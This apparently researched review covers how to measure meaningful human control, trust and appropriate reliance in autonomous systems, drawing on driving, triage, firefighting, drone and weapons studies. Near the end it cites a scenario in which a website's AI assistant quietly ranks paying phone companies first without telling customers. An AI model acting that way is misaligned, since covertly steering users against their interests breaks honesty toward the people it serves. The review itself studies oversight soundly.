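| Ability to predict | Share of vehicles for which the commander predicts the system's response | Share of staged encounters for which the commander predicts the robot's response | Share of an agent's file changes that users predict from its plan |

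Shared headings make omissions easier to see. The robot's supplier couldn't report only recognition accuracy, because it would also have to explain what people can do once the robot is underground. But the supplier could still choose a threshold that is easy to meet under each heading. A regulator also couldn't rank the three systems by adding up the rows, because a minute's delay with the coding agent isn't equivalent to an hour-old report about the tunnel.

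Calvert (2025) gives a more developed version of this idea in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that existing frameworks for weapons and automated driving are too specific to transfer easily to other fields. He reviewed work on defence, driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with related concepts, and derived principles from the literature, which he used to build a framework for any autonomous system.

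The framework divides a system into general components and connects them to people at different distances from the technology. In a car, the driver is close ("proximal") and controls it through her driving. Designers, regulators and society are further away ("distal") and exercise control by changing the system or the rules around it. Calvert criticises Kwik's weapons framework because it concentrates on the operator, although many other people can influence the system.

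Calvert's framework would be especially useful for the tunnel robot, since assessing only the operator during the mission would show no control at all. It would also make it harder for a supplier to test one well-trained operator and ignore the commander, the instructors and whoever chose the recognition software. But Calvert expects people in each field to work out the detailed conditions for their own systems. The framework gives general guidance on where to look for control, while the amount required depends on the use case.

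Calvert also describes a method he and colleagues published in 2024 to score the tracing condition in automated driving. It identifies the parts of the driving system, including the driver, vehicle and traffic environment, and evaluates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Researchers can therefore build a numerical score within one field, where it might help people compare two cars.

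Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who write about autonomous weapons, have a better answer to the worry about easy tests. They propose a set of "if-then" rules. As Calvert summarises them, the "if" part describes what mission a weapon is on, where people will deploy it and how it will perform its tasks. The "then" part specifies the kind of human control that this combination requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini also distinguish three policies that a rule might apply:

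- Under boxed autonomy, a person confines the system to an operational box.
- Under denied autonomy, a person controls every critical event.
- Under supervised autonomy, people monitor the weapon at all times and intervene when necessary.

Amoroso and Tamburrini combine these rules with a strict default: unless an agreed exception applies, people must keep the highest level of control over the weapon. A developer therefore gains nothing by describing the use case vaguely, because a vague description won't qualify for an exception. For the tunnel robot, the default would require a person to choose and approve each target. Nobody can do that without a communication link, so the robot could map the tunnel but couldn't use force. To get permission for it to use force, its supporters would have to persuade others that boxed autonomy is enough in that kind of tunnel.

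The default has weaknesses too. Suppliers might lobby for generous exceptions, or describe a crowded tunnel in terms that fit the rule for an empty one. Requiring human approval can give people control in name only, as it did for the lookout who had three seconds. The "then" part of each rule therefore needs a test of whether people can exercise the control it requires.

Claude Code already has something like a strict default, because users must approve each action unless they change the settings. Many users do change them, as the rates of automatic approval show, and they can do so without asking anyone. That may be fine for a programmer working on her own files. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini want exceptions to come from international agreement, so that a commander who finds the approvals tedious can't turn them off.

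NATO's HFM-330 group also favours tailoring in its final report. The report is dated December 2025, and GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* gives its release date as 14 January 2026. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the group identified 17 potential methods for ensuring control, from design guidelines to metrics for situational awareness and organisational training. The group stressed that there is no universal solution. It described meaningful human control as part of a complex system of people, organisations and technology that needs attention throughout an AI system's life.

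The group also developed a "holistic bowtie model" to show how the methods relate. According to GovConExec, the model links human-machine systems to organisations and societies, and to larger systems such as Earth and space. A model this broad may help people notice that a training course and a warning light address different parts of the same problem, but it can't by itself determine how bright the light should be or how many drivers have to respond to it.

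Several years of work by a NATO research group is good evidence that experts haven't found one method that works everywhere, though not proof that such a method is impossible. The group hopes its 17 methods will lead to further research on practical solutions. Meanwhile, a long list of methods gives a supplier more tests to choose from. The group wants different stakeholders involved from the early stages of development, which could help if some of them are free to reject the supplier's choice. A buyer can go further by fixing the use case, method and threshold before any supplier reports a result.

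## What have experiments found when they measured human control in one use case?

Researchers have measured human control in only a few use cases, mostly by asking people how much control they felt they had. The most detailed experiment, a driving-simulator study from 2026, also recorded what people did and found few links between their behavior and how much control they felt. In a simulation of medical triage, health workers felt most in control when they made every decision themselves, although many changed their decisions to agree with a computer. A questionnaire alone therefore seems a poor way to tell meaningful control from nominal control.

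### Sharing a steering wheel

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator to test whether measurements of their driving matched their sense of control. The drivers wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel that could push back, but they had no pedals. Their car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane country road behind traffic doing 40 km/h, so it repeatedly had to overtake in the oncoming lane.

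In every trial with automation, the software failed once without warning, steering towards a motorcyclist as if it hadn't detected him. The car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told the drivers that the software might make such mistakes and that they would have to step in.

The experiment compared two ways of dividing the steering:

- In shared control, the driver and the software could both turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver corrected the software by pushing against it.
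- In traded control, the software let go as soon as the driver applied more than a slight force. It began to take over again once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

After some practice, each driver did one trial without automation and four in each mode, in random order. A trial lasted about 100 seconds. After each automated trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed: that the driver had sufficient control, that the car understood the driver, that the driver understood the car, that the two worked together, and that the driver felt responsible. The other two were about safety and trust.

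George and colleagues expected shared control to do better on eight measures of behaviour, and the data supported four of the predictions. With shared control, drivers reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations sooner, intervened more often, needed a lower maximum force, and stayed further from a collision. There was no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved, how often drivers reversed the wheel, how far they strayed from the software's path, or how much their steering conflicted with the software's.

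Part of the difference in interventions may come from how the researchers counted them. In shared control, they counted one each time the driver and software began to pull in opposite directions. In traded control, they counted one each time the driver's force switched the software off, and the software stayed off for at least a second after the driver relaxed. Three quick corrections could count as three interventions in shared control but only one in traded control. The researchers also used different signals to detect the driver's reaction in the two modes. A buyer comparing two cars would need a definition of intervention that worked the same way in both.

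### One link out of fifteen

More importantly, George and colleagues tested 15 predictions to find out whether measures of behaviour could replace the ratings. If so, researchers could measure a driver's control from the car's records instead of a questionnaire.

| What drivers rated | Measures expected to predict it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Reaction time, maximum force, wheel reversals, smoothness, time to collision | None confirmed; reaction time went the opposite way |
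| The car understood my intentions | Conflict over the wheel, number of interventions | Conflict confirmed |
| I understood the car | Conflict, wheel reversals | None confirmed |
| We worked towards the same goal | Conflict, maximum force, wheel reversals, number of interventions | None confirmed |
| I felt responsible | Number of interventions, distance from the software's path | None confirmed |

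The confirmed link was that the more conflict there was between driver and software in a trial, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The estimated slope was −0.34, with the other measures and the steering mode held constant. The researchers measured conflict by multiplying the driver's turning force by the software's whenever the two opposed each other and were above a small threshold. For example, a driver who pulls left with 2 newton metres while the software pulls right with 1 has a conflict score of 2 at that moment.

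This link is probably real. If none of the 15 relationships existed and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 54% chance that at least one test would meet the usual 5% threshold. A strict correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.33%. The p-value for conflict (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no link) was 0.1%, which is still below the threshold. The finding isn't very surprising, since people who have to fight a steering wheel are unlikely to feel that it understands them.

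Conflict would also make a poor measure of control. A driver who does nothing applies no force, so the conflict score stays at zero even as the car hits the motorcyclist. In shared control, drivers who had higher conflict scores seemed to feel more in control, with a slope of 0.39. That result comes from an exploratory analysis without a correction for multiple tests, so it may be due to chance. If it holds up, reducing conflict would make drivers feel better understood but less in control.

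The links in the 14 failed predictions may still exist, because an experiment with only 24 drivers could easily have missed weak ones. George and colleagues also suspect that drivers judge a car by particular moments, such as a shove at the wrong time, and that averaging over the whole trial hides them. They call their results preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation and warn against generalising from them.

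That caution is justified. The participants were 23 to 36 years old, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, and could crash without getting hurt. They also met a failure in each of eight short trials, so they had more reason to stay alert than a commuter whose car has steered perfectly for six months. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. At 50 km/h, the car covers 28 metres in 2 seconds and 361 metres in 26. An average reaction time from 24 alert people is a poor guide to the slow end of that range, where control is most likely to fail.

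### Triage with an AI adviser

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) studied triage in a simulated pandemic. They relied on interviews and ratings because doctors doing triage don't use a physical control, such as a steering wheel, that researchers could measure. Seven health care professionals sent patients home, to a general ward or to intensive care. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited.

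The participants first handled 16 patients alone. They then worked with an AI agent in three ways:

- As an adviser, the agent recommended a treatment for each patient and the human decided.
- With divided work, the agent took the routine patients and passed the moral dilemmas to the human, who could change the division.
- With full autonomy, the agent decided everything and the human could only watch.

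For the second and third arrangements, the agent used rules based on each participant's answers to a questionnaire about which patients should have priority.

The participants thought aloud as they worked, then rated eight statements from 1 to 5 and gave an interview. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote the statements themselves because they found no validated questionnaire for this kind of control. The statements covered topics such as time pressure, responsibility for patients and discomfort with decisions. None was directly about control, and the researchers used the ratings mainly to guide the interviews.

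Five of the seven participants ranked the adviser first, mostly because they felt they had complete control over the decisions. Six liked full autonomy least because they couldn't overrule the agent. With divided work, they valued being able to take patients back, but five strongly agreed that it was hard to keep an overview. The agent could fill the last intensive care bed while they were thinking about another patient. Average agreement that they felt responsible was 4.58 with the adviser and 4.16 with divided work, a difference too small to mean much with so few people.

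Participants described the adviser's recommendations as confirmation when they agreed with them, and many took disagreement as a sign that they should change their decision. They assumed that the advice reflected what doctors generally do. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. But the researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts who had no limit on the number of beds. The adviser offered explanations that might have helped participants judge its advice, but they hardly read them because they felt they had no time.

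All seven participants had the final say over each patient and felt in adequate control. But when they gave up their own judgement for the opinion of ten laypeople they took for doctors, their control was at least partly nominal. We can't tell how often this happened or whether it harmed any simulated patients, because van der Waa and colleagues didn't report how many decisions changed. They had also proposed checking the team's behaviour against ethical guidelines and people's moral values, but in this first study they explored only how much control people felt they had.

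Everyone also tried the arrangements in the same order, with full autonomy last, so some of the dislike for it could come from tiredness after a session of about two hours. But the participants knew the work, and they rated the realism of both the task and its pressures at about 76 out of 100. Their reactions are therefore more informative about triage than students' reactions would be.

### Firefighting robots and crews with several drones

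Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) looked for measures that depend less on people's feelings. Their paper, *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, reports an online discussion of about 90 minutes among five experts on meaningful human control. It proposes a computer firefighting game for a later experiment, although George and colleagues describe the work as having already quantified control in that game.

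The experts discussed a robot that searches a burning building. It makes routine decisions itself and passes morally sensitive ones to a human operator, such as whether to send firefighters into danger to reach a victim. Sometimes it will mistake a sensitive decision for a routine one, and the operator has to notice and take the decision back. Verhagen and colleagues call it a hit when the operator does this and a miss when the operator doesn't. A false alarm is an intervention in a decision that really was routine. They then define two rates:

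hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

true discovery rate = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Suppose the robot keeps 100 decisions for itself and 10 of them are morally sensitive. An operator who takes back 8 of the sensitive decisions and 4 routine ones has a hit rate of 80% and a true discovery rate of 67%. An operator who takes back all 100 has a hit rate of 100% and a true discovery rate of 10%.

Two of the experts thought that the hit rate mattered for meaningful human control but the true discovery rate didn't, because a human is still in charge after an unnecessary intervention. That is reasonable for a few false alarms, but the second operator is back to controlling the robot remotely and would soon fall behind in a real fire. Verhagen and colleagues sensibly keep both rates in their proposed method.

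The method also tests what operators know. Researchers pause a simulation at random moments, ask the operator about the situation and the robot's behaviour, and record the percentage of correct answers. They then interview the operator about any misses. All the experts agreed that the reason for a miss matters. The robot needs improving if the operator missed a decision because it sent too many messages, but the operator may need training if they didn't recognise a moral problem.

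These results feed into a "cascade" of four scores for the tracing condition. The scores cover how much operational control is exercised, how involved the operator is, how well the operator can understand and interact with the robot, and how well the operator understands their moral responsibility for it. After the first step, no score can be higher than the one before. An overloaded operator might get 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the lower final score but may be easier to help, because one problem, such as too many messages, can cause both zeros. The experts therefore wanted to see all the separate scores.

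They also rejected a pass mark for the final score. They said control comes in degrees, so designers should aim for the highest score possible, and one expert objected that a threshold automates a decision people should make themselves. But a fire brigade still has to decide whether to buy the robot, and countries set a legal alcohol limit for drivers even though drunkenness also comes in degrees. A better reason to avoid a pass mark here is that the cascade relies partly on subjective scores, and nobody has shown that a score of 3 is safer than a score of 2.

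The driving, triage and firefighting experiments each involved one person and one machine. *Team Metrics* (van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder case of several people controlling several drones. In their abstract for a NATO meeting in Amsterdam on meaningful human control, the researchers call for measures of teaming, coordination and readiness that cover the people and machines together, but they report no experiment or results.

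Suppose three operators share twelve drones, and each answers every prompt on their own screen within two seconds. A drone could still fly into closed airspace because each operator thought a colleague was watching it. Evaluators would miss this problem if they measured only average response time, but would find it if they recorded how long each drone went unwatched. Calvert and colleagues cite research that found accident rates about 100 times higher for unmanned aircraft than for piloted ones, which they attribute mainly to poor control systems and interfaces.

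### Which measures recur?

The table puts the four pieces of work side by side. Only the first two measured anybody.

| Use case | What counted as control | Behavioural measures | Questionnaire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving (George and colleagues) | Four properties of meaningful control, three of them rated by the driver | Reaction time, interventions, time to collision, steering force and conflict, path of the car | Seven statements, rated 1 to 10 | One of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings confirmed |
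| Pandemic triage (van der Waa and colleagues) | Feeling able to keep decisions in line with one's own values | None reported | Eight statements, rated 1 to 5, plus interviews | People felt control over decisions they could change directly |
| Firefighting robot (Verhagen and colleagues) | Being able to trace the robot's behaviour to a person who understands it | Proposed: hit rate, true discovery rate, answers to questions during pauses | Proposed: ratings and an interview afterwards | Experts favoured scores without a pass mark |
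| Several people and several drones (van Miltenburg and colleagues) | Adequate oversight by the team as a whole | Called for: teaming, coordination and readiness | None described | No measurements |

The experiments most often measure felt control and felt responsibility. Researchers can ask about both in any use case, but that doesn't make the answers comparable. A driver and a nurse could both rate their control 8 out of 10, though the driver would be thinking about a steering wheel and the nurse about beds.

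Steering force, wheel reversals and smoothness could be measured only because the task was driving. Counts of occupied beds would be just as specific to triage, and a rule against sending firefighters into extreme heat applies only to fires. Even reaction time can be measured only if there is a definite moment when the machine starts to go wrong. The researchers programmed such a moment into the simulator. A bad recommendation about a patient may have no such moment, because a nurse can reconsider it until the patient has moved to another ward.

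The best candidate for a behavioural measure that works across use cases is whether people catch the machine's mistakes. The hit rate for the firefighting robot measures this directly. A similar measure would work for a driver who avoids a motorcyclist, a nurse who rejects bad advice or a crew that notices a straying drone. Neither experiment reported such a measure, although both could have. The nine behavioural measures in the driving study include how close the car came to a collision, but not the share of failures that drivers caught.

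This measure would still need a different test in each use case, because somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. That is easy when a car is heading for a motorcycle. For the firefighting robot, people have to agree on which decisions are morally sensitive. Verhagen and colleagues were working on a questionnaire with the Rotterdam fire department to identify those decisions.

### Did people have the control they felt they had?

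People often felt they had more or less control than they actually had. In the simulator, drivers rated how well the car understood their intentions, although it couldn't understand them because its software followed a recorded path with fixed settings, whoever was driving. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make people feel understood. A manufacturer could therefore raise this rating without making the car respond better to its driver.

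Drivers also felt more in control in the trials where they reacted later. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which makes drivers more aware of their own influence. Shared control produced both higher ratings of control and faster reactions, which counts against complacency as an explanation. The result may also be due to chance, since its p-value of 1.4% isn't significant after the strict correction for 15 tests. Either way, the data don't support the idea that people who feel more in control react faster.

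Drivers felt highly responsible in both steering modes. The researchers had reminded them that they were responsible, and the reminder seems to have been enough to make them feel that way, whether or not the system let them act on it. This is worrying because a person in a moral crumple zone may readily accept the blame that others assign to them.

None of the triage participants felt that they exercised control through the questionnaire about their priorities, but their answers could decide who got intensive care. The agent gave patients 3 points for severe symptoms and 2 for average ones. It then added a quarter of a point for each of the participant's four preferences (age, profession, gender and family) that the patient matched, and subtracted a quarter for each that the patient didn't. It sent patients with at least 2.5 points to intensive care if a bed was free. A patient with average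 symptoms who matched all four preferences would therefore score 3 and go to intensive care, while a severely ill patient who matched none would score 2 and go to the general ward.

So the participants felt in control when they followed an adviser's suggestion at the last moment, but not when they set rules that could override the severity of an illness. van der Waa and colleagues think the feeling depends on how soon people see the effects of their actions. If they are right, people in other use cases will also report more control on questionnaires when they act late than when they act early. Lookouts at the military base might report more control over their three-second prompts than a commander reports over the score limits, although the limits affect who dies far more than the prompts do. Designers who tried to maximise felt control would then keep the prompts and neglect the limits.

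The students in Douer and Meyer's experiments had a reasonable sense of how much they contributed, but they had plenty of practice with each aid. People have much less experience to judge from when a system rarely fails. Calvert and colleagues describe the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which 346 people died after faulty sensors fed wrong data to a new automatic control system. The pilots didn't know that the system was installed. Before take-off, they would probably have said that they had sufficient control of the aircraft.

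van der Waa and colleagues nevertheless treat felt control as part of meaningful control, and they have a practical reason. Participants who didn't feel responsible for the agent's decisions had little motivation to supervise it, and somebody who has stopped supervising can't intervene in time. Too much control can be unwelcome as well. The soldiers in TNO's search-and-rescue simulation valued a robot with some "professional discretion" of its own, as van Diggelen and colleagues report.

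A low rating is therefore a useful warning that people may give up on a task, but a high rating shows only that they are comfortable with it. The researchers could have tested whether that comfort was justified in the triage simulation by making four of the adviser's 16 recommendations clearly wrong. They could then have compared how many of those four each participant rejected with how much control that participant reported.

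## Can trust be given a number?

Laura Humphrey told the Berlin panel that she had looked at metrics for trust but didn't believe in measuring it with numbers. The workshop ranked trust first among its concerns, even though participants called the word imprecise. That ranking makes sense because people who trust a machine too much stop checking it, and people who trust it too little ignore it or switch it off. Either mistake can ruin a system that works well. Humphrey's doubt also makes sense, because "trust" can mean a feeling about a machine, a quality of the machine or something people do with it. Her doubt applies most to the feeling and much less to what people do.

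### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) uses Lee and See's classic definition of trust. They define it as the attitude of someone who expects a machine to help with her goals, although she can't be certain that it will and has something to lose if it doesn't.

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is whether the machine deserves it. Lee and See divide trustworthiness into performance (how well the machine works), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). Reliance is behaviour, such as a lookout at the military base confirming an attack because the system recommended it.

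Trust, reliance and trustworthiness don't always match. A lookout who distrusts a score of 61% may confirm it anyway because there is no time to do anything else. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) likewise notes that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust much. A radiologist may trust her software and still read every scan herself because the law requires it. And if a supplier installs a faulty update overnight, the software becomes less trustworthy while everybody's trust in it stays the same.

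Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. A higher trust score therefore isn't necessarily better.

### Asking people how much they trust a machine

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published what is now the most widely used questionnaire. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers usually reverse the scores for the negative statements and combine all 12 into a single number.

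In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the questionnaire on 270 people. Each person read a short description of an AI system that had performed either well or badly.

| System | Average trust after bad performance | Average trust after good performance |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 2.95 | 4.55 |
| Virtual assistant choosing a phone plan | 3.38 | 5.03 |
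| Medical diagnosis app | 2.66 | 4.66 |

The scores changed in the expected direction for all three systems. They were also reliable in the sense that people answered the 12 items consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 (the maximum is 1). People with higher scores were more likely to say they would follow the system's advice. But nobody used a system, and people who have just said they trust an imaginary app will probably also say they would follow its advice.

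A consistent questionnaire can still be biased. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the Jian questionnaire is skewed towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires, criticise how Jian and colleagues developed it (*Trust in Automation*, 2025). The developers tested single words, but the final version consists of statements, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had tested those.

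Combining the trust and distrust items into one score is also a problem. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), an independent test found that trust and distrust were separate factors, and McGrath and colleagues also found two factors. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) criticises reversing the distrust items and adding them to the rest.

Suppose one lookout is both confident and wary, and gives every statement a 6. After reversal, each negative item counts as 2, so the average is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12, or about 4.3. Another lookout has no opinion and gives every statement a 4, for an average of 4.0. The two scores are almost the same, although people at the base would much prefer the first lookout. One of the negative statements is "I am wary of the system", so sensible caution lowers the score.

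Trust also changes during use, but researchers usually hand out the questionnaire at the end. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports an experiment in which 75 people did 40 memory trials with an automated aid and rated their trust after each one. Two biases affected how they adjusted their ratings: outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and a contrast effect (judging something by comparison with something else). Asking more often can therefore track changes in trust, but some of those changes will have little to do with how good the machine is.

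### Behaviour and physiological signals

Researchers can also watch what people do, or record how their bodies react. The table compares the three approaches, with examples from the base.

| Approach | What it captures | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The attitude people report | A lookout rates the system 5 out of 7 | People may misjudge their own attitude, or the questions may be biased |
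| Behaviour | Whether people act on the machine's output, check it or take over | A lookout confirms 90% of prompts | People may confirm because they are rushed, or because they already agreed |
| Physiological signals | Arousal and other bodily states | A lookout's heart rate rises at each prompt | Fear of the vehicle may look the same as distrust of the software |

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) warns that physiological signals are hard to interpret because bodily states have a complex relationship with trust. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) treats drivers' heart rate and skin response as signs of arousal and measures trust with a six-item questionnaire. *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset from a driving simulator, includes heart rate measured every second but uses drivers' own ratings as the true level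 of trust. Software trained to predict those ratings from heart rate will reproduce any bias in them.

Most studies measure trust with questionnaires. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of studies on trust in humanlike machines, counts 46 studies that relied only on people's own reports and 7 that also used objective behaviour. In 5 of those 7, people responded to hypothetical scenarios or static pictures instead of interacting with a machine. Many researchers also write their own questions, which makes scores hard to compare even between studies of similar robots. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) found custom questions in 26.5% of the robot studies it reviewed and validated tools in 20.6%.

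Trust questionnaires and behaviour don't agree well enough for one to replace the other. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. Averaging the correlations across such experiments wouldn't help much, because the experiments use different scales, tasks and definitions of reliance. The driving-simulator study also collected trust ratings, but none of its 15 predictions linked them to behaviour.

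### Two operators with the same acceptance rate

An accurate record of how often people accept a system's findings can hide whether they accept the right ones. Suppose software checks 100 scans for tumours and is right about 90 of them. Anna and Ben each review all 100 findings, accepting 90 and rejecting 10. Anna rejects the ten errors, so she makes the right decision every time. Ben accepts all ten errors and rejects ten correct findings, so he is right only 80 times.

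Both have an acceptance rate of 90%. They may also give the same trust rating, and if both believe the software is right nine times out of ten, both have perfectly calibrated trust. Yet Ben's results would have been better if he had let the software make every decision.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes measures for AI tools that help people find a home, makes a similar point about acceptance rates, using the example of a buyer who accepts a recommendation for an overpriced house without checking it. It advises companies to track both acceptance and how well the recommended homes suit people when they visit.

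The usual remedy is to measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This takes at least two numbers. Anna accepts all of the correct findings and rejects all of the errors, while Ben accepts 89% of the correct findings and rejects none of the errors.

But those numbers don't show how much the software influenced either of them. Ben might have reached the same wrong answers without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

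- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

### Separating too much reliance from poor judgement

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. For example, Ben did worse than the software alone, which suggests that he should have relied on it more. But he also accepted all its errors, which suggests that he relied on it too much.

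Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that somebody follows the AI, given that the AI disagrees with her own first answer. They then use four scores:

- *B* is the score the person actually achieves.
- *R* is the best score that anyone could achieve by using all the available information to choose between the two answers in each case.
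- *R*₀ is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it.
- *R*ₘ is the best score possible for somebody who follows the AI as often as this person does but chooses the cases perfectly.

The most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case is *R* − *R*₀. Guo and colleagues express two kinds of loss as shares of that gain:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

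discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Suppose Anna and Ben each write down their own answers first and disagree with the software about 20 of 100 scans. The software is right about ten of these, and they are right about the other ten. Both they and the software are right about the remaining 80. If each right decision earns one point, a person would score 90 by either always or never following the software. If the scans contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the best possible score is 100. The table adds Clara, who has the same first answers but always follows the software.

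| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reliance level | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Ben's reliance level is ideal, and all of his loss comes from following the software on the wrong scans. He could raise his score to 90 by always or never following it, but to do any better he has to learn which scans to follow it on. Clara's loss comes entirely from following the software too often.

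Guo and colleagues found people with Ben's problem when they reanalysed earlier experiments. In one experiment, people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explaining the advice hadn't helped because it made people rely on the AI too much. People followed the advice too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would probably have helped very little.

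In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that a person who always picked the better answer, their own or the AI's, would have scored only slightly higher than one who always followed the AI. If a hospital got the same result for its software, it should ask what the human reviewer was there to do.

The measure is harder to calculate for real cases, because nobody knows the best possible score. If every scan is unique, an analyst who treats the recorded cases as the only possible ones will assume that a perfect reviewer would know every answer. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate. The measure also needs a value for each kind of mistake, which the hospital would have to decide.

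### Why the right level of reliance depends on the use

Those values can change which decision is appropriate. Let *p* be the probability that an output is right, *a* the cost of accepting a wrong output and *r* the cost of rejecting a right one. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and rejecting has an expected cost of *pr*, so a person who can't check any further should accept only if

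*p* > *a* / (*a* + *r*)

If the score at the base is accurate, 61% means that an attack has a 61% chance of being right. If killing a harmless driver is as bad as letting an attacker through, the limit for confirming an attack is 50%, so the lookout should confirm. If it is four times as bad, the limit is 80% and the lookout should refuse, even though the score and the lookout's trust in it are the same.

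People seem to take stakes into account to some extent. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when the right answer matters more to them, such as when checking an email to their boss rather than judging the mood of a tweet.

Checking also takes time. If a radiologist spends five minutes on each of the 100 scans and the software makes 10 errors, she spends 50 minutes per error. If the software makes one error in 1,000 scans, she spends about 83 hours per error. That may be worthwhile when the software looks for tumours, but not when it sorts holiday photos. The lookout at the base has no time for such checks.

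Operators also differ in how well they can detect errors. Suppose a reviewer knows nothing about scans and accepts a random share *q* of the software's findings. On average, she will be right 90*q* + 10(1 − *q*) times in 100, which is highest when she accepts everything. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her best level of reliance is 100%, and her control is nominal. The hospital should train her or replace her with somebody who can read a scan, since asking her to be more sceptical would make the results worse.

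Most of the experiments are a poor guide to how expert reviewers behave. Twenty of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis examined used novices, and seven used simulated AI. Novices tend to rely more on AI as the task gets harder, so a radiologist may behave quite differently. Raees and Papangelis also warn that the same metrics may not suit tasks with different complexity and stakes.

Finally, people may have good reason to trust the software but not the organisation behind it. Körber's 2019 questionnaire, reproduced in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), includes the statement "The developers are trustworthy". In a scenario by McGrath and colleagues, a website's AI assistant recommends phone plans but puts companies that have paid at the top of the list without telling the customer. The assistant may be capable of finding the best plan, but the customer would be wrong to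 trust the motives of the organisation behind it. She should check the top recommendation more carefully than she would if nobody had paid for it.

### Measuring the machine's responses instead

Erin Chiou, one of Gutzwiller's co-authors, has since worked on an alternative to trust scores. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee (not the Lee of "Lee and See") argue that researchers have concentrated too much on giving operators the right information at the right time. In complicated situations, people may have too much information, or may still face a hard decision after reading it all. Chiou and Lee propose a relational view, which takes the person and the machine together as the smallest unit to study. Trust then depends partly on how the machine responds to what the person wants and intends at that moment.

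They hope to make this view testable by measuring "responsivity", the ability to anticipate and provide what is useful in a particular situation. They have five working criteria. The examples from the base are illustrations.

| Criterion | What the machine should do | Example at the base |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Have the resources for its task and give timely notice when it doesn't | Warn the lookout that fog has made the scores unreliable |
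| Human-centred | Anticipate the person's needs and notice missed signals | Sound an alert if the lookout hasn't seen a prompt |
| Collaboration | Make the division of work clear and take appropriate initiative | Show which vehicles the lookout has to judge |
| Contextualisation | Monitor and interpret changes in its surroundings | Recognise that a road closure has changed the usual traffic |
| Prioritisation | Put shared goals above one person's goals when they conflict | Keep alerting a lookout who wants fewer interruptions |

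These criteria are more practical than a trust score because they identify problems that a designer can fix. If lookouts rate their trust at 3 out of 7, the supplier still has to find out why, whereas a failure to warn anybody about fog shows the supplier what to change. Chiou and Lee also point out that a fast response can be disruptive, which testers would miss if they measured only speed.

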